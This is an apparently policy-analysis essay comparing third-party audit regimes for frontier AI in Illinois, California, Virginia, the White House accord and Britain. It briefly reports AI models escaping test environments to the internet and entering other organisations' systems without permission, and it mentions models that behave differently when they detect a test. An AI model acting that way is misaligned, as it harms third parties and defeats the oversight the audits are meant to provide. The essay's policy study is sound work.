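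Each company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework must describe how the company assesses these risks, when it applies safeguards, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it handles risks from its own internal use.

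The auditor checks whether the company has complied. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60% on a test of biological-weapons knowledge. The auditor would confirm that the company ran the test and that a model scoring 65% got the safeguards, but wouldn't have to decide whether 60% was the right threshold. LNE's process certificate has the same limitation, since the company and its customer agree on the acceptance criteria.

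A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalties give the audit some force, because the state's Attorney General could use a report that documents a breach as evidence. They also give companies a reason to promise little in their frameworks. An unfavourable audit doesn't by itself stop a company from releasing a model, whereas a European notified body can refuse the certificate that a medical device needs.

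**Access.** Auditors get all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. The company can require them to read the material on its premises and can restrict note-taking, much as in the secure rooms that Casper and colleagues proposed. The bill doesn't mention a right to test a model or examine its weights. An auditor could argue that testing is necessary, but the company could reply that records are enough to check compliance with a framework.

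**Independence.** Neither the company nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The company still chooses and pays its auditor, as the Gujarat plants did before Duflo's experiment. Auditors need "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts on frontier-model safety, but no state body has to approve them.

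In its report, the auditor says whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, assesses the company's internal controls, names the staff involved and explains the methods. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The company can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also receive the redacted version, so they may be unable to judge whether the company removed too much.

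### California: who may call themselves an auditor

California's two laws regulate auditors but don't require any developer to hire one. AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors by January 2029, and from then on nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. The other law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A test of how often a chatbot invents facts therefore probably wouldn't need a registered auditor unless compliance with a state law depended on the result.

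CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the bill's independence rules became looser as it moved through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while working on the audit, although an auditor who hopes to join the client next year has much the same reason to be lenient as one already negotiating. It adds a general ban on interests and relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence, which might cover recent employment but leaves more room for argument.

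Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the disclosure and independence rules. They already answer to the state's accountancy board, which would investigate complaints about their AI audits. But the board's experience is with accounts, and an independent accountant may not know how to test a language model.

SB 813 adds a higher status, that of independent verification organization (IVO). By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set the criteria for designating IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. It must consider whether applicants can assess the risks of an AI system, employ enough technical experts and manage conflicts of interest. IVOs may charge market rates to the companies they assess, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. They report every year on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding, but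 the law doesn't require them to publish what they find.

Since California doesn't require anyone to use an IVO, the designation may be most useful in Illinois, where a developer could cite it as evidence that its auditor is competent. But California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois audit requirement begins, so the first Illinois auditors will probably start work without a designation.

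Virginia has gone less far. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend a law, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, which campaigns for such laws, expects a licensing bill in early 2027.

### How SB 813 lost its liability protection

The first version of SB 813 was much closer to Scherer's proposal.

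| Version | What the auditors would do | Effect on a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Original bill, 2025 | Certify AI systems | Courts presume that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care |
| June 2026 | Check systems against a minimum legal standard or a stricter "advanced" one | No presumption; failing a standard doesn't by itself create liability |
| Signed, September 2026 | Assess risks, if a company asks them to | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

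LegiPlex's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* describes the original version of the bill, under which private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organisations (MROs) would have issued the certificates. Scherer's plan put developers without a certificate at a disadvantage and left victims of certified systems with an ordinary negligence claim. The bill would instead have given certified developers a presumption in their favour, without changing the position of other developers. People who sue for negligence already have to prove carelessness, and the presumption would have made this harder. A developer could also have chosen the MRO whose certificate was easiest to get.

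As it stood in January 2026, SB 813 would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). Fathom, an AI policy non-profit, was behind the bill, and the Senate passed it by 31 votes to 7. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reported that the lawmakers proposing SB 813 and AB 1405 announced in June that they would amend the two bills to work together.

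The June version gave the commission seven members, including an AI safety researcher, a workers' representative and the president of the accountancy board or a designee. The commission would have written standards for both AI systems and auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, calls that version's IVOs "super-auditors" because they would assess whether a system went well beyond legal compliance.

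The signed law has neither the commission nor the two levels of standard. A developer can still tell a court that an IVO audited its model, and the injured person can point out what the audit did not cover. The rule covers audits done "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter", but the only criteria the law clearly requires the agency to set are for auditors, not for AI systems. Courts may have to decide what counts as such a standard.

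### Supporters and opponents

The main business objection to AB 1405 was that AI auditors lacked objective standards. The California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" for this reason, according to Citizen Portal, and warned that a registry would lead to audits of questionable quality. The chamber represents companies that could one day have to pay for audits, but the objection is fair. A registry shows who an auditor is and perhaps who pays them, and a buyer could mistake the registration number for a mark of quality. Delaying the registry until 2029 gives the agency some time to develop standards. Waiting until they are complete would also be a problem, because auditors have to practise before anyone can tell which methods work.

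According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois use nearly identical definitions, and OpenAI supported the laws and endorsed their shared framework as the basis of a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". Illinois law lets developers comply with federal rules instead, provided that those rules require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

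Anthropic wants more than Illinois requires. In 2024 it argued that companies, governments and academics should develop third-party testing gradually, because nobody yet knew the right standards. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the risks had arrived and called for mandatory third-party testing of models above a computing threshold, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He argued that authorities should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

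This is close to Tutt's pre-market approval. But aviation is a less encouraging model than it sounds, because the industry's draft standard for neural networks does not cover functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic, which are the failures that concern Amodei.

Anthropic also published a framework for outside evaluators, which the California committee quotes at length. Evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models and question its staff. They would publish a review covering the quality of the report's analysis, any disagreement with its main claims and whether the redactions were appropriate. They could generally publish what they liked, except confidential information. The Illinois bill doesn't guarantee this freedom to publish, and it doesn't require the auditor's report to include an opinion on the redactions.

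### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September rests on promises alone. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
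2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks use a similar arrangement. External audits would have been relevant to several recent incidents, including four in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. An external auditor could check, for instance, whether a company's test environments are cut off from the internet, since an internal team that had helped to build them might miss a connection.

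The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also summed up the terms as "police yourselves". State law might give the promises a little force, because the Illinois bill forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

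In December the White House published dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out. (SpaceX, which now owns xAI, appears in its place.)

By the end of 2026, each company is to set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to adopt minimum internal standards for those controls and try to convene the independent board committee.

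The auditors therefore start a month before the standards are in place. They can use January to plan and to learn how the company works, but an audit needs requirements set beforehand. Each company will write its own minimum requirements, so two could both pass even if one had much weaker controls. The auditors don't have to finish by any set date, so a company could meet every deadline without anyone completing an audit.

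Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, or agree on a scope that excludes the worst risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on the auditors' work. Schellman sells AI audits, including for AIUC-1, and such rules would suit an established firm. But the gaps are real, and the state laws fill only some of them.

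| | Illinois | California | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers hire an auditor? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | They have promised to |
| Who decides which auditors qualify? | The developer, within general rules | The state | Each company |
| What does the auditor check? | Compliance with the law and the company's own framework | Controls needed to comply with state law | Whether the company's controls work |
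| Who sees the result? | The public, with redactions | The client | A committee of the company's board |

Redactions can make even a published result impossible to check. Suppose an Illinois auditor concludes that a developer's safeguards against biological misuse comply with its framework, and the developer redacts the test results, citing public safety. The reason is plausible, since details of how a safeguard failed could help somebody get round it. But a company hiding weak evidence could give the same reason, and readers couldn't tell the difference.

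A second auditor could examine the same unredacted evidence without publishing it, much as technicians in Gujarat repeated measurements. None of the new American measures provides for this.

### Britain: certify people first

All of these measures need competent auditors. The British government's plan for AI assurance, its term for audits, tests and similar checks, starts with the people who carry them out. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British market, which contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. It suggested this contribution could reach £18.8 billion by 2035. Independent providers made up a fairly small part of the market.

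Buyers have trouble telling good providers from bad ones. The law firm Wiggin (2025) lists the lack of standard quality benchmarks among the barriers that the roadmap identifies. According to Burges Salmon, another law firm, the government considered addressing the problem by certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting whole firms. It chose to begin with individuals and treated the other two options as longer-term goals. It wanted to build up skills and voluntary standards first, and to raise quality without much bureaucracy.

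That order makes sense while the methods are changing. An accreditor needs an agreed standard to check a firm against, and certifying a process in 2025 might have fixed in place a testing method that was obsolete a year later. A professional certificate can cover more durable skills, such as sampling properly or recognising a conflict of interest. By June 2026 BCS, the professional body for computing, was leading this work in a national consortium, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*.

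Even a well-trained auditor may come under pressure to soften a report if their employer depends on one large client. California's IVO criteria address the firm's independence. Britain also wants assurance to be a growing export industry, but firms that sell assurance have little to gain from telling customers how limited it is.

### How much assurance?

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, supports outside assessment in principle but thinks badly designed rules could do harm. Its paper *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that assessors could miss the most consequential ways risks arise, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York's hiring law as an example of a law too narrow in scope to change much.

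The American measures are open to all three criticisms. An Illinois auditor who reads records may not notice that a model behaves differently when it detects a test. The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk excludes a chatbot that gives thousands of people harmful medical advice one at a time, since no single incident injures more than 50. SB 813 as first written would have protected certified developers from lawsuits by people they injured.

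Better drafting can't solve two problems that the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes: evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to, and experts disagree about which risks matter most. It would help if auditors at least stated how thorough they had been.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At level 1, outsiders examine particular systems for a limited time with limited access, much as the better outside testers already do. Higher levels require deeper access and rely less on what the company tells auditors. At level 4, auditors would verify a company's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tried to deceive them. Governments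 might need that much assurance to rely on an international treaty about AI.

The scale measures the strength of the evidence, not the system's safety, so a dangerous model could receive a very thorough audit. The scale would still make the White House promises easier to compare. Two companies could both announce on 31 December that they had hired an external auditor, even if one auditor was hired for two weeks of interviews and the other was given months of access to models and internal data. Level 4 is a long way off because it would need something like a reliable proof of which data and training produced a model.
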